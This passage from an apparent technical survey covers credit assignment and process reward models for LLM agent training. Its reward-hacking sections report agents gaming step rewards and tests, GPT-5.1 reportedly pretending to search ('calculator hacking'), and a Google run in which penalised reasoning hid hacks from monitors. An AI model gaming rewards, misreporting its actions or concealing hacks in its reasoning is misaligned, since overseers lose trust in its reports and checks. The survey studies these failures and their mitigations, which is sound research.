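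This labelling rule detects whether success is still possible, but not how likely it is. In the failed coding run from earlier, with 16 continuations per step, the agent's chance of success is 0.30 after it opens the wrong file. At least one continuation then succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁶, or more than 99%, so the step almost always gets the same label as the harmless first one. After step 6, the chance is only 0.05, but the label is still "good" 56% of the time. The share of successful continuations would be a better label, because it estimates the chance of success.

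### What a score can mean

Early work on PRMs did not precisely define a correct step. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) proposes two axioms: a solution with only correct steps reaches the right answer, and a solution with any incorrect step does not. These axioms imply that a step is correct if at least one correct solution contains it, and that every step after an incorrect one is also incorrect.

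This definition doesn't suit agents, because they can often undo their mistakes. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a web agent that clicks the wrong button and then goes back. Opening the wrong file in the coding run was a correct step under the two axioms, because the agent could still have recovered. Scores for agents' steps therefore usually measure something other than correctness.

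Suppose a shopping agent must log in before it can order anything. It always does so, and it then completes the order 60% of the time. The same login step gets very different scores:

| What the score means | Score for logging in |
|---|---|
| Correctness | Correct |
| Expected success, *Q* | 0.60 |
| Advantage, *Q* − *V* | 0.60 − 0.60 = 0 |
| Contribution to the goal | High, since the agent can't order without logging in |

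The step is correct and necessary, but its advantage is zero because the agent always takes it. If the agent logged in only half the time and failed whenever it didn't, *V* would be 0.30 and the advantage of logging in would be +0.30. An advantage of zero is fine for training, because the agent has nothing left to learn at this step, but it is a poor measure of whether the task required the step.

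"Progress" is the most ambiguous term. For Setlur and colleagues it meant the change in the chance of success, which is zero for logging in. *DeltaTTG* (2026) measures it by the amount of work left, which a separate model estimates. Changes in that estimate determine how the credit for the final result is divided among the steps. Logging in would earn credit by this measure because less work remains afterwards.

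A PRM that predicts expected success assigns credit in the sense used so far. When the tools are deterministic, subtracting each score from the next gives each step's advantage. Such a PRM works much like the critic in PPO, but developers can train it separately and also use it to choose actions while the agent runs.

### Labels from the agent's own runs

Step labels are harder to get for tool use than for mathematics, because people often can't judge a step by itself, and sampling continuations from a step requires restoring the environment to its state at that point.

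Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, avoids restoring anything by running the agent many times on the same tasks. The label for an action is the average final reward of all the runs that contain this action in this state:

*Q̂*(*s*, *a*) = average of *R* over the runs that pass through (*s*, *a*)

(The full formula also lets rewards count for less the later they come.) The PRM learns to predict these labels by minimising

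loss = −[ *Q̂* · log *Q*(*s*, *a*) + (1 − *Q̂*) · log(1 − *Q*(*s*, *a*)) ]

which is lowest when the prediction equals the label. The agent then trains to choose actions with high scores while staying close to its previous policy, since the PRM has only learned from that policy's runs. The new policy produces new runs, and the cycle starts again.

Choudhury tested this on ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The agent may take up to 30 actions per task. Over three rounds of training, the success rate of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, 85.8% and finally 88.1%. Letting the PRM pick the best of 16 candidate actions at each step raised this to 91.0%. The paper doesn't include the same training with uniform credit, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from scoring steps.

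The labels are also less specific to each step than the formula suggests. Choudhury notes that relatively few states occur in more than one run, and an action that occurs in only one run gets that run's result as its label. All the late steps of a failed run may therefore be labelled 0, including the sensible ones, and the PRM has to learn which steps were sensible from similar situations across many runs.

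With too few runs, the scores become unreliable. When Choudhury trained a PRM on 10,000 runs, the agent's success rate eventually fell from 82% to 70% while its scores kept rising, which suggests that the agent had begun to exploit errors in the PRM. In another experiment with 10,000 runs, the success rate fell from 64% to 32% before it recovered. Choudhury made this training more stable by mixing in the advantage under a second, reference policy μ:

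new label = (1 − α) · *Q̂*(*s*, *a*) + α · *A*^μ(*s*, *a*)

With α = 0.5, the success rate rose steadily to 82%, although the reference policy succeeded only 65% of the time. But the estimate of *A*^μ came from 70,000 runs, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the formula and how much from the extra data.

A variant called InversePRM needs no final rewards. It learns to distinguish an expert agent's steps from the learner's own, using 10,000 demonstrations by the expert. Two rounds of training brought the same 3-billion-parameter model to 86.6%, compared with 63.4% from imitating the demonstrations directly.

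### Learning changes between steps

Xi and colleagues also call their method AgentPRM, but their PRM, *M*, learns both the expected success after each step and how it changes from one step to the next. Writing *M*ₜ for its score of step *t*, the loss is

½ (*M*ₜ − *Q̂*ₜ)² + β · [ (*M*ₜ − *M*ₜ₋₁) − (*Q̂*ₜ − *Q̂*ₜ₋₁) ]²

Both terms are zero if the PRM reproduces its labels exactly, so the second adds no new target. It changes how heavily the loss penalises different errors. If two neighbouring scores are both 0.10 too high, the second term adds nothing. If one is 0.10 too high and the next is 0.10 too low, the difference between them is off by 0.20, and the second term adds 0.04β because this error would make a harmless step look harmful.

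The labels come from temporal difference learning, which combines the PRM's current estimates with what happened later in the run:

*Q̂*ₜ = *M*ₜ₋₁ + δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

Here δₜ is the change in the estimated chance of success at step *t*, with the final reward replacing the last estimate. This version leaves out discounting. Suppose the PRM's estimate is 0.40 after step 1 and 0.50 after step 2, and the run succeeds at step 3, for a reward of 1. The changes are +0.10 at step 2 and +0.50 at step 3. With λ = 0.95, the value used in the experiments, the label for step 2 is 0.40 + 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.975. A λ of 0 gives 0.50, the PRM's own estimate, and a λ of 1 gives the final reward. In short runs, a λ of 0.95 therefore keeps the labels close to the final reward.

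This method needs no extra continuations from intermediate states. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, labeling each step from 16 continuations used 1.9 times as many tokens, and the PRM trained on those labels led to 70.5% of tasks solved, compared with 76.0% for this method. Those labels counted a step as good if any one continuation succeeded, so using the success rate instead might have narrowed the gap.

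In the main tests, a PRM guided a search that tried several actions at each step and kept the most promising ones. Xi and colleagues compared it with a PRM that gives each step the final reward of its run. With the widest search and a 3-billion-parameter agent, the results were:

| Environment | Final reward as label | Xi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop, shopping | 54.5% | 76.0% |
| BabyAI, moving through a grid world | 89.1% | 89.8% |
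| TextCraft, crafting items | 44.3% | 56.7% |

Each test had only 90 to 100 tasks, so the difference on BabyAI means little, but the one on WebShop is large. The search also requires environments where the agent can try several actions from the same state. Choudhury considers this kind of search impractical for agents whose actions have uncertain effects.

### Critics that know the answer

During training, developers often have information that the agent lacks, such as a reference solution. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives this information to the critic. In the paper's programming tasks, the agent has to write a Python function from an incomplete description. It has up to ten rounds to question a language model that plays a colleague and can see the reference code. Ten hidden tests then determine whether the function is correct.

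The critic learns from pairs of runs on the same task, a better one (+) and a worse one (−). If *o* is the conversation so far and *c* the reference code, it minimises

loss = −log σ( β · Σₜ *A*(*o*ₜ⁺, *a*ₜ⁺, *c*) − β · Σₜ *A*(*o*ₜ⁻, *a*ₜ⁻, *c*) )

This has the same form as the DPO loss, but uses a sum of step scores for each run. Each score *A* measures how much more probable the tokens in the agent's message are under the critic than under a frozen copy of the original model, averaged over those tokens. No label identifies which message made the run better, so the critic has to learn this from many pairs and from the reference code.

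To train the agent, Zhou and colleagues sample 16 possible messages at each point. They take one at random from the half that the critic scores higher and one from the other half, and use them as a DPO pair. The agent never sees the reference code. These are the success rates for Llama-3.1-8B on the programming tasks:

| Training | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 22.4% |
| Imitation of successful runs | 28.2% |
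| Step scores, critic without the reference code | 31.2% |
| DPO on whole runs | 34.4% |
| Step scores, critic with the reference code | 40.4% |

Scoring steps without the reference code did worse than comparing whole runs, so the benefit came from a better-informed critic, not from dividing the credit by step alone. The critic also needed more than 3,000 training runs to beat DPO on whole runs.

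A critic that knows the answer can reward a lucky guess. If the description doesn't say what the function should do with an empty list, the agent may guess correctly, and the critic will score that guess highly. But the agent can't see the reference code, and the same guess is wrong in some other tasks, while asking the colleague works in all of them. Asking therefore still scores higher on average across tasks, but for diagnosing a single run the scores have the same flaw as the lottery example, where the winning numbers were already in the envelope.

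Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CriticSearch*, use a judge with no training for the task. After a search agent finishes, a frozen language model reads the whole run and the correct answer, and labels each step "good" or "bad". A good step gets a score of 1 divided by the number of good steps in the run, and a bad step gets 0. Each step's advantage then combines this score with the usual GRPO advantage of the run:

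step's advantage = 0.25 × step score + 0.75 × run's advantage

In a failed run with a GRPO advantage of −0.77 and three good steps out of four, each good step gets 0.25 × ⅓ − 0.75 × 0.77 = −0.49, and the bad step gets −0.58. The judge's scores reduce the penalty for good steps but don't remove it.

Averaged over four sets of questions that require several searches, an agent with 7 billion parameters answered 35.3% correctly without the judge's scores, 36.6% with a judge that didn't know the answers, and 38.4% with one that did. With a larger judge, this agent's average fell slightly to 37.7%, but a smaller agent improved. TARL, another 2025 method, also has a language model judge each turn after an agent's conversation with a user has ended.

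A single score also doesn't explain why a step was judged good or bad. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) argues that such scores often miss subtle errors in reasoning or tool use, and proposes instead giving the model written guidance drawn from its runs.

### When seeing the rest of the run helps

*Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of what a judge sees from the effect of the question it answers. The paper studies decision models, which return a choice or a score between 0 and 1 instead of free text. The judge sees either the run up to the action or the whole run, without being told whether it succeeded. It then answers either whether the task will succeed after this action (Value) or whether the action helped to achieve the goal (Progress).

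Value is a poor question for a judge that sees the whole run, because the answer for every step is just whether the run succeeded. Liu, Zhu and colleagues tested this on 462 ALFWorld runs with JEV, a closed decision model from TypeSafe AI. Within a run, JEV's Value scores were only 0.05 higher for actions that completed a subgoal than for actions that changed nothing. With the Progress question, the difference was 0.36.

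Seeing what happened later matters most for preparatory steps. In one run, the agent had to put a heated mug in a cabinet. It first put the mug there cold, then took it out, heated it and put it back:

| Action | Score from the run so far | Score from the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Put the cold mug in the cabinet | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Go to the microwave | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Open the microwave | 0.20 | 0.76 |

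JEV scored the pointless first trip to the cabinet higher than going to the microwave, even though it was given the whole run and the later steps made clear why the agent had gone to the microwave. Its scores therefore track contribution to the goal only roughly, and they aren't advantages.

For training, each action's GRPO advantage goes up or down by half the difference between its score and the group's average score. These are the success rates of a 1.5-billion-parameter agent trained in this way:

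| What the judge sees | Question | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge, GRPO only | – | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| Run so far | Value | 79.0% | 67.7% |
| Run so far | Progress | 78.3% | 66.6% |
| Whole run | Value | 69.3% | 68.3% |
| Whole run | Progress | 82.9% | 71.4% |

JEV completed only 42.9% of the ALFWorld tasks when it chose the actions itself. A model can therefore be a useful judge of steps that it would not have taken, at least when its input includes what happened afterwards. Scoring a whole training run of 19,200 agent runs cost 22 to 30 US dollars, which is far cheaper than replay.

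The gain over GRPO is less certain than the differences between the four judges, because Liu, Zhu and colleagues took the GRPO results from an earlier paper. *TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that GRPO with the same 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 77.9% on ALFWorld and 71.4% on WebShop, and the WebShop figure equals the best result with JEV's scores. The set-ups may differ, but a baseline taken from another paper can't show how much the judge added. The differences between the judges are also uncertain, because they come from repeated tests of each trained agent, which don't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

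### Rubrics for each transition

*TRCA* addresses the stage of training when almost every run fails. In a sample of early runs by a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 96.5% failed, and 85.6% of GRPO's groups of runs contained no success. Such groups give GRPO no learning signal. But human annotators and a language model found something useful in 72.2% of the actions in failed runs, such as a valid operation or a step towards the goal.

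Before training, a language model writes a list of conditions, a rubric, for each type of task. The conditions cover three things:

- **Evidence:** the step revealed something relevant to the task.
- **Execution:** the step completed a required operation or subgoal.
- **Invalidity:** the environment could not interpret or carry out the action.

During training, the method checks each step against these conditions without calling a judge, using the state before the action, the action and the state after it. One reward counts every condition the step meets, with invalid actions counted as negative. A second reward counts evidence and execution conditions only the first time the run meets them. The step's total reward is 20% of the first plus 80% of the second.

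Suppose that picking up a sponge meets a condition worth 0.5, and the agent picks it up three times, putting it down in between. The first reward gives 1.5 in total and the second only 0.5, so the combined reward is 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.7. Picking the sponge up once would give 0.5, so repetition still gains 0.2, compared with 1.0 under the first reward alone. Using only the second reward would remove that gain, but it led to a lower success rate on ALFWorld, 88.3% against 92.0% for the mixture.

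For each step, the method then adds up the rewards from that step to the end of the run, and it compares these totals between steps taken in similar situations. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it reached 92.0% on ALFWorld and 78.4% on WebShop. The strongest earlier method in the comparison was GraphGPO, which compares actions across a graph of the states that different runs visited. It reached 91.7% and 75.5%. The ALFWorld difference is well within the variation between training seeds, so the rubrics' benefit is clearer on WebShop.

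The rubrics work well in these environments partly because the requirements are easy to write down. Anyone familiar with the task type knows that if the task asks for a clean sponge, the agent has to wash it. A rubric for fixing bugs can reward running the tests, but it can't reward opening the right file unless its author already knows where the bug is.

### Steps that a program can check

Some step rewards don't require prediction. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) derives a contract for each operation from its declared input and output types, and a program checks whether the step satisfies it. The paper contrasts this with PRMs, which need step labels and can be gamed. *StepTool* (2024) rewards both the success of a tool call and its contribution to the task. According to Li, Chen and colleagues, StepSearch rewards each search based on the new information it finds and penalises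 redundancy.

These checks can establish different things. In the coding run, the request to open the wrong file was valid, so it would have passed a contract on types. Measuring whether a search found useful information requires some standard for what counts as useful. StepSearch takes that standard from reference material prepared in advance, which limits it to tasks where such material exists, as Zhang, Huang and colleagues point out.

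Even a formal check can mislabel a step if the step has to be translated first. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains a model to check mathematical proofs, using training labels from Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs. It translates each written step into Lean and labels the step correct if Lean accepts the translation. In one example, a step correctly used the fact that *x* − *y* divides *x*ᵐ − *y*ᵐ, but the translation referred to the theorem in a form that the installed library didn't accept, so the step was labeled as misapplying the theorem.

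### Accuracy on harder and longer tasks

In mathematics, PRMs have had trouble with problems harder than those in their training data. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that existing PRMs usually failed to generalise beyond GSM8K and MATH, and did worse than language models prompted to criticise each step. Those PRMs are now old, and differences in how steps are labelled can cause part of such a gap. *LeanPRM* marks the first step that lacks a justification, while ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding errors in solutions, counts a missing justification only if it makes the solution invalid. *LeanPRM* suggests that this difference explains most of its model's shortfall on ProcessBench, but doesn't test this directly.

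There is less evidence on agents. *ToolComp* (2025), a benchmark for agents that combine several tools, called process supervision for tool use under-explored and tested PRMs by having them pick the best of 30 runs. Such a test can show that a PRM recognises good runs, but not that it can locate the step that made them good. For *CriticSearch*, people labelled the steps of 20 runs, and the best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with them about 80% of the time. AgentProcessBench has far more labelled steps, but its labels are about correctness. A PRM that correctly gave the shopping agent's login an advantage of zero would disagree with an annotator who marked the step as correct.

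Most of these experiments also used short runs. The search agents made at most four searches, the programming agents had ten rounds, and the ALFWorld runs in the decision-model study had at most 30 actions. Liu, Zhu and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to software engineering, where runs of 40 to 70 steps are common.

There is a mathematical reason to expect longer runs to be harder. The chance of success changes at every step, and the squares of these changes add up, on average over many runs, to the variance of the final reward:

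average of Σₜ (*V*(*s*ₜ₊₁) − *V*(*s*ₜ))² = *V*(*s*₁) · (1 − *V*(*s*₁))

For an agent with a 0.40 chance of success, this is 0.24. Over 8 steps, the typical (root-mean-square) change per step is √(0.24 / 8) = 0.17. Over 64 steps, it is only 0.06. If a PRM's estimates of these changes are usually off by 0.10, it can still pick out many of the important steps in the 8-step run, but most of what it reports in the 64-step run will be error. It could still detect a rare large drop, such as one caused by the agent accepting a misleading test.

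A judge can also be useful when its scores don't determine the size of the credit. PROVER, the method in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), has a judge choose which segment of a run to examine, then estimates that segment's advantage from fresh continuations. If the judge picks an unimportant segment, the estimated advantage should be small, so the mistake wastes computing time but doesn't give the agent misleading credit.

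## How do agents exploit rewards for single steps?

Suppose a developer trains a search agent with a reward of 0.1 for every valid search and 1 for a correct answer. A run with one search and a correct answer receives 1.1, while a run with twelve searches and an incorrect answer receives 1.2. If these two runs form a GRPO group, the mean is 1.15 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the correct run gets an advantage of −1 and the incorrect one gets +1. Training then makes every step of the incorrect run more probable, including its answer.

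Twelve searches and a right answer would earn 2.2, so the reward doesn't favour wrong answers as such. But the agent can always issue another valid search and may not yet know how to find the answer, so it will probably learn to search more before it learns to answer correctly. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) calls this kind of behaviour reward hacking, where an agent gets a high reward through weaknesses in the evaluation instead of doing the intended task.

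A correctly estimated advantage would not have this weakness. A search that finds nothing new leaves the chance of success unchanged, or lowers it by using up the step budget, so its advantage is zero or negative. The fixed 0.1 doesn't estimate credit, and Zhang accordingly classes reward shaping separately from methods that estimate how much an action contributed to the result. Scores from PRMs and judges are meant to estimate credit, but training against them also favours any action whose score is too high.

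### Documented cases

*Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland et al., 2026) trained coding agents with a reward for completing each stage of a plan, in addition to the final reward. A language model judged whether agents had met some of the conditions for completing a stage. One such condition required repeated attempts to fix and retest the code, but an agent could satisfy the judge by running the same test command several times.

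The remedy was a guard program that penalises repeated commands, commands that do nothing and similar rituals. To test it, the researchers trained a model with 9 billion parameters for 30 updates with and without the guard. Without it, the agent repeated commands 66.8% more often than before training and made 18.7% more tool calls than the guarded agent. It solved 49.4% of SWE-Bench Verified, compared with 56.0% for the guarded agent and 44.0% for the untrained model, so the exploit removed about half of the gain from training. The guarded agent showed almost none of the listed rituals, but the researchers used the same checks to penalise rituals and to count them, so the count would miss any ritual that wasn't on the list.

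OpenAI had a similar problem in a released model, GPT-5.1. According to an OpenAI passage that Jayjader reposted on a forum, a training bug rewarded superficial use of the web tool, and the model learned to use the browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. OpenAI called this "Calculator Hacking" and found that it made up most of the model's deceptive behaviours at deployment.

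It is easier to count tool calls than to tell whether the agent used the results. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes agents that call a search tool as required and then guess the answer from what they already know. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) names this kind of failure "tool-call hacking".

Rewarding the quality of search results can fail too. *SAGE* (2025) trained an agent to rewrite search queries and gave it a higher reward when the rewritten query retrieved better documents. The original query already retrieved good documents, so the agent quickly learned to copy it. *SAGE* then added a penalty for exact copies, but an agent could presumably avoid it by changing one word.

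### Step rewards that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to add step rewards without changing which policy is best. Their method, potential-based shaping, gives every state a number Φ(*s*), its potential, and rewards a move from *s* to *s*′ with

*F*(*s*, *s*′) = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

Here γ is the discount, the factor by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. Leaving the discount out (γ = 1), the shaping rewards of a whole run add up to

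[Φ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + [Φ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)] + … + [Φ(end) − Φ(*s*ₙ)] = Φ(end) − Φ(*s*₁)

In the sum, each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the final potential is always zero, the sum is −Φ(*s*₁), whatever the agent did. The total rewards of all runs from the same starting state therefore shift by the same amount, and the ranking of those runs stays the same. With a discount below 1, the factor γ in the formula makes the discounted terms cancel in the same way.

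In the search example, let Φ be 0.1 times the number of valid searches so far. Each search still earns 0.1, but ending the run after twelve searches subtracts 1.2, because the potential drops to zero. The total reward is now 0 for the wrong run and 1 for the right one.

This potential prevents the exploit but gives the agent no useful information. A better one would estimate the chance of success. Suppose it is 0.2 at the start and rises to 0.7 when a search finds the key document. That search earns 0.5, repeating it earns nothing, and a right answer then earns 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, for a total of 0.8. Twelve fruitless searches and a wrong answer earn −0.2 in total. This is 1 less than the successful run, the same gap as with the final reward alone.

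The same cancellation works from the middle of a run, where the rewards from step *t* onward add up to *R* − Φ(*s*ₜ). The potential acts as a baseline, lowering *Q* and *V* by the same amount and leaving every advantage unchanged. An inaccurate potential can make training noisier or slower, but it can't make a useless search the better choice.

The proof requires several things that training software can easily get wrong:

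- **The potential depends only on the state.** For an LLM agent, the state includes the history, so counting past searches is allowed.
- **Every ending has a potential of zero.** This includes runs that hit the step limit. If the software omits the last deduction, the twelve-search run keeps its 1.2.
- **The discount matches.** The γ in the shaping formula must be the one that training applies to later rewards.
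- **One version of Φ scores the whole run.** If a retrained model takes over halfway, the middle terms no longer cancel.

The effect of potential-based shaping also depends on how training uses the rewards. Shaping shifts the total reward of every run in a group by the same amount, so it has no effect in GRPO on whole runs, which subtracts the group's mean. It helps only if each step's advantage is based on the rewards from that step onward. If training credits each step with only its own reward, each search still earns 0.1 and the deduction applies only to the final answer, so the exploit returns.

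### Valuing a run by its worst step

Ordinary reinforcement learning values a step by the sum of the rewards that follow it, and adding up raw PRM scores in this way creates an incentive to collect high-scoring steps. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, propose a method called PURE that uses the lowest score instead. If *r*ₜ is the PRM's score for step *t* of *n*, the value is

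*G*ₜ = min(*r*ₜ, …, *r*ₙ) for steps up to and including the worst one, and 0 for later steps

In practice, PURE multiplies each score by a weight that is larger for lower scores and then adds up the results as usual:

*r*ₜ* = *r*ₜ · exp(−*r*ₜ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(−*r*ⱼ/*T*)

As the temperature *T* approaches zero, only the worst step keeps its score. The paper's example is a solution to a mathematics problem in which the first three steps are preliminary thinking and the other six attempt the solution. With *T* = 1, the two methods give these values before any baseline:

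| Step | PRM score | Sum from here on | PURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, thinking | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2, thinking | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3, thinking | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5, first error | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

The sum strongly encourages thinking and discourages attempts at a solution, and models trained on it learned to think without solving anything. Training collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, the average score on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 before training to about 30. With PURE, training was stable for more than 200 updates.

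PURE delayed the exploit but didn't prevent it. Around update 270, the PRM's scores rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had learned to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The PRM processes text from left to right, so its score for such a step can't take into account that no solution follows. This eventually happened in every experiment that used only PURE's PRM scores.

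Checking the final answer on a random tenth of the training problems kept training stable. The resulting model averaged 53.3 on the five benchmarks, compared with 48 to 49 for models trained with either kind of reward alone. Almost all of that gain came from AMC23, which has only 40 problems, so the evidence for stability is stronger than the evidence for the higher score.

These experiments covered mathematics, where one wrong step usually ruins a solution, but agents can recover from many mistakes. If a coding agent opens the wrong file, notices its mistake and then repairs the bug, PURE would still value the early part of the run by the low reward for opening the wrong file. Adding a step also can't raise the minimum reward, which removes the incentive to pad a run but may discourage useful exploration.

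### Gates, caps and retrained scorers

A simpler remedy is to gate step rewards, giving them only if the run succeeds. *LexiHorizon* (2026), which trains search agents, multiplies a bonus for searching by the reward for the answer and also limits the bonus. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists a similar method for code, Posterior-GRPO, which rewards reasoning only if the program works.

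These are the totals for the search example, with an arbitrary cap of 0.3 in the last column:

| Run | Plain bonus | Potential-based | Worst search only | Gated | Gated and capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 searches, wrong | 1.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 search, right | 1.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 12 searches, right | 2.2 | 1 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 1.3 |

The gate removes the reward for the wrong run, but padding a successful run still doubles its reward. The cap greatly reduces the reward gained by padding.

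*SAAS* (2026) penalises unnecessary searches, but only when the answer is fully correct. For questions that need searching, the penalty is α · max(0, *N* − *N*_min), where *N* is the number of searches and *N*_min is the fewest in any correct run in the group. This penalty also needs a limit, because with α = 0.1 and *N*_min = 1, a correct answer after twelve searches would receive 1 − 1.1 = −0.1, less than a wrong answer. One lucky guess after a single search could also set the minimum too low for the whole group.

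Gates have a larger drawback early in training, when most runs fail. Most groups in the early runs that *TRCA* examined contained no success, so a gate would have withheld all their step rewards.

In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang and colleagues give stage rewards only when all runs in a group fail or at least 75% succeed, because in other groups the final reward of +1 or −1 already provides a useful signal. The stage reward adds or subtracts 0.5 in a successful run and 0.2 in a failed one. Steps in failed runs therefore score at most −0.8, and steps in successful runs score at least 0.5 unless the guard flags them. A flagged step scores −1 or lower, even in a successful run. The guard never gives a positive reward, so the agent can't raise its score by triggering it.

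The cap offers less protection when all runs fail, because the method still divides by the standard deviation and can turn the difference between −0.8 and −1.2 into a full-sized advantage. In those groups, only the guard stops the agent from gaining by pleasing the judge.

Retraining the scorer can correct some of its errors as the agent changes. Choudhury did this after each round of training, Cheng and colleagues recommend it, and the ARCO method updates its rubrics for individual steps along with the policy. But retraining helps only if the new labels are correct and arrive in time. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the PRM scores while still checking some final answers, the model began to produce long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker accepted, and training collapsed within five updates. Retraining after each round would have come too late, and the same checker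 would have labeled the repetitive solutions as good.

### Rewards that reach the reasoning

A step usually contains written reasoning as well as a tool call, and GRPO gives both the same advantage. A small training run at Google, which was not part of any production model, shows why this matters. Google analysed the run to estimate how training affects a model's reasoning, according to its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

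During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent, but signs of it in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% reflects a real increase in hacking, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1).

In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the mentions to stop in the other run, but not that such pressure would always have as large an effect.

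Developers should therefore base penalties for reward hacking on the tool calls and their effects. They can also apply the negative advantage only to the tokens of the tool call, and train the reasoning tokens on the final reward. This keeps the reasoning useful for finding mistakes, since the prompted models that Xu and Gao tested relied on it to find the failing step.

This separation may not be complete. *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports that penalising only a model's final output can also change its reasoning. Reasoning that looks harmless makes a harmless output more likely, so training reinforces both. The experiments used a small model, Qwen3-4B, on text puzzles. Excluding the reasoning from the penalty's update would prevent this reinforcement, but the same parameters produce the reasoning and the tool calls, so training one can still affect the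 other.

### Rewarding only the result

Developers can't avoid reward hacking just by dropping step rewards. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) trained agents on a betting game, two grid puzzles and WebShop, with a single reward for each whole run. The agents reasoned in varied ways at first, but on the simpler tasks they later fell into the "echo trap" mentioned earlier, repeating fixed phrases and often performing worse.

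In PPO training on the puzzle Frozen Lake, the spread of rewards within groups dropped sharply at update 40, but the average reward did not collapse until update 90, so the average was a late warning sign. Training only on the 75% of tasks where rewards varied most extended stable training on Frozen Lake from 100 to 140 updates, and keeping only 50% avoided the collapse. This filtering helped GRPO less. These results may not apply to larger agents, because the models in the games had only 0.5 billion parameters, and WebShop, with a 3-billion-parameter model, showed no collapse.

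The agents also wrote reasoning that didn't match the state of the game, since the reward depended only on success. *RAGEN* concludes that agents need rewards that take their reasoning into account. Judging by Google's run, though, a reward based on what the agent writes may change the text without improving the decisions.

Search agents rewarded only for the final answer develop bad habits too. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) found that some answered without searching when they needed outside information, repeated queries or issued invalid searches. Runs with these faults retrieved less of the relevant evidence and reached a correct answer less often.

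If agents can see the tests that determine the final reward, they can exploit those too. In *SpecBench* (2026), coding agents found solutions that scored well on the visible tests without properly implementing the program. More search didn't reliably fix this, and the most severe cases often became worse. Potential-based shaping wouldn't help, because it leaves the best policy under the final reward unchanged, even if that policy is to cheat on the tests.

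## Can credit be computed without re-running the environment?

Replay needs extra runs, and process reward models and judges need an extra model. GRPO-style training already produces two kinds of data that can partly replace these: several runs of each task with their final rewards, and the probability that the policy gave to every token it wrote. Researchers have found several ways to compute credit for single steps from these data. Two of the methods below, Tree-GRPO and CARL, restart the agent partway through a run, but the restarts replace some of the full runs that GRPO would otherwise have made.

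### Comparing actions taken in the same state

Several runs of one task often pass through the same state. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, use these repetitions to compare actions. Their method, GiGPO, runs the agent eight times on each task and then looks up which states occurred more than once. The actions taken in one such state form a group. Each action's return is the sum of the later rewards, with the discount γ:

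*R*ₜ = Σₖ γᵏ⁻ᵗ · *r*ₖ, from step *t* to the end of the run

The step-level advantage compares this return with the group's average, and GiGPO adds it to the usual GRPO advantage of the whole run:

step-level advantage = (*R*ₜ − mean of the group's returns) / *F*

total advantage = GRPO advantage + ω · step-level advantage

*F* is either the standard deviation of the group's returns or simply 1, and the experiments use ω = 1.

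Suppose three runs of a shopping agent reach the same page of search results. Two open the first product and succeed, while the third goes to the next page and fails. Without discounting, the returns are 1, 1 and 0, and their mean is ⅔. With *F* = 1, the step-level advantages are +⅓, +⅓ and −⅔. The group's mean estimates *V* for that page, and each return estimates *Q* from a single run.

A mistaken action can still earn positive credit here. In an example from the paper, an agent opens the wrong product, goes back to the results and then opens the right one. Suppose γ is 0.95, the wrong click comes four steps before the end, the right click comes two steps before it, and another run fails after going to the next page. The returns are 0.81, 0.90 and 0, so the advantages are +0.24, +0.33 and −0.57. The right click gets more credit than the wrong one only because of the discount.

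GiGPO scored 9 to 13 percentage points higher than GRPO on ALFWorld and WebShop, using models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Its extra calculation took about half a second of a six-minute update.

### When states seldom recur

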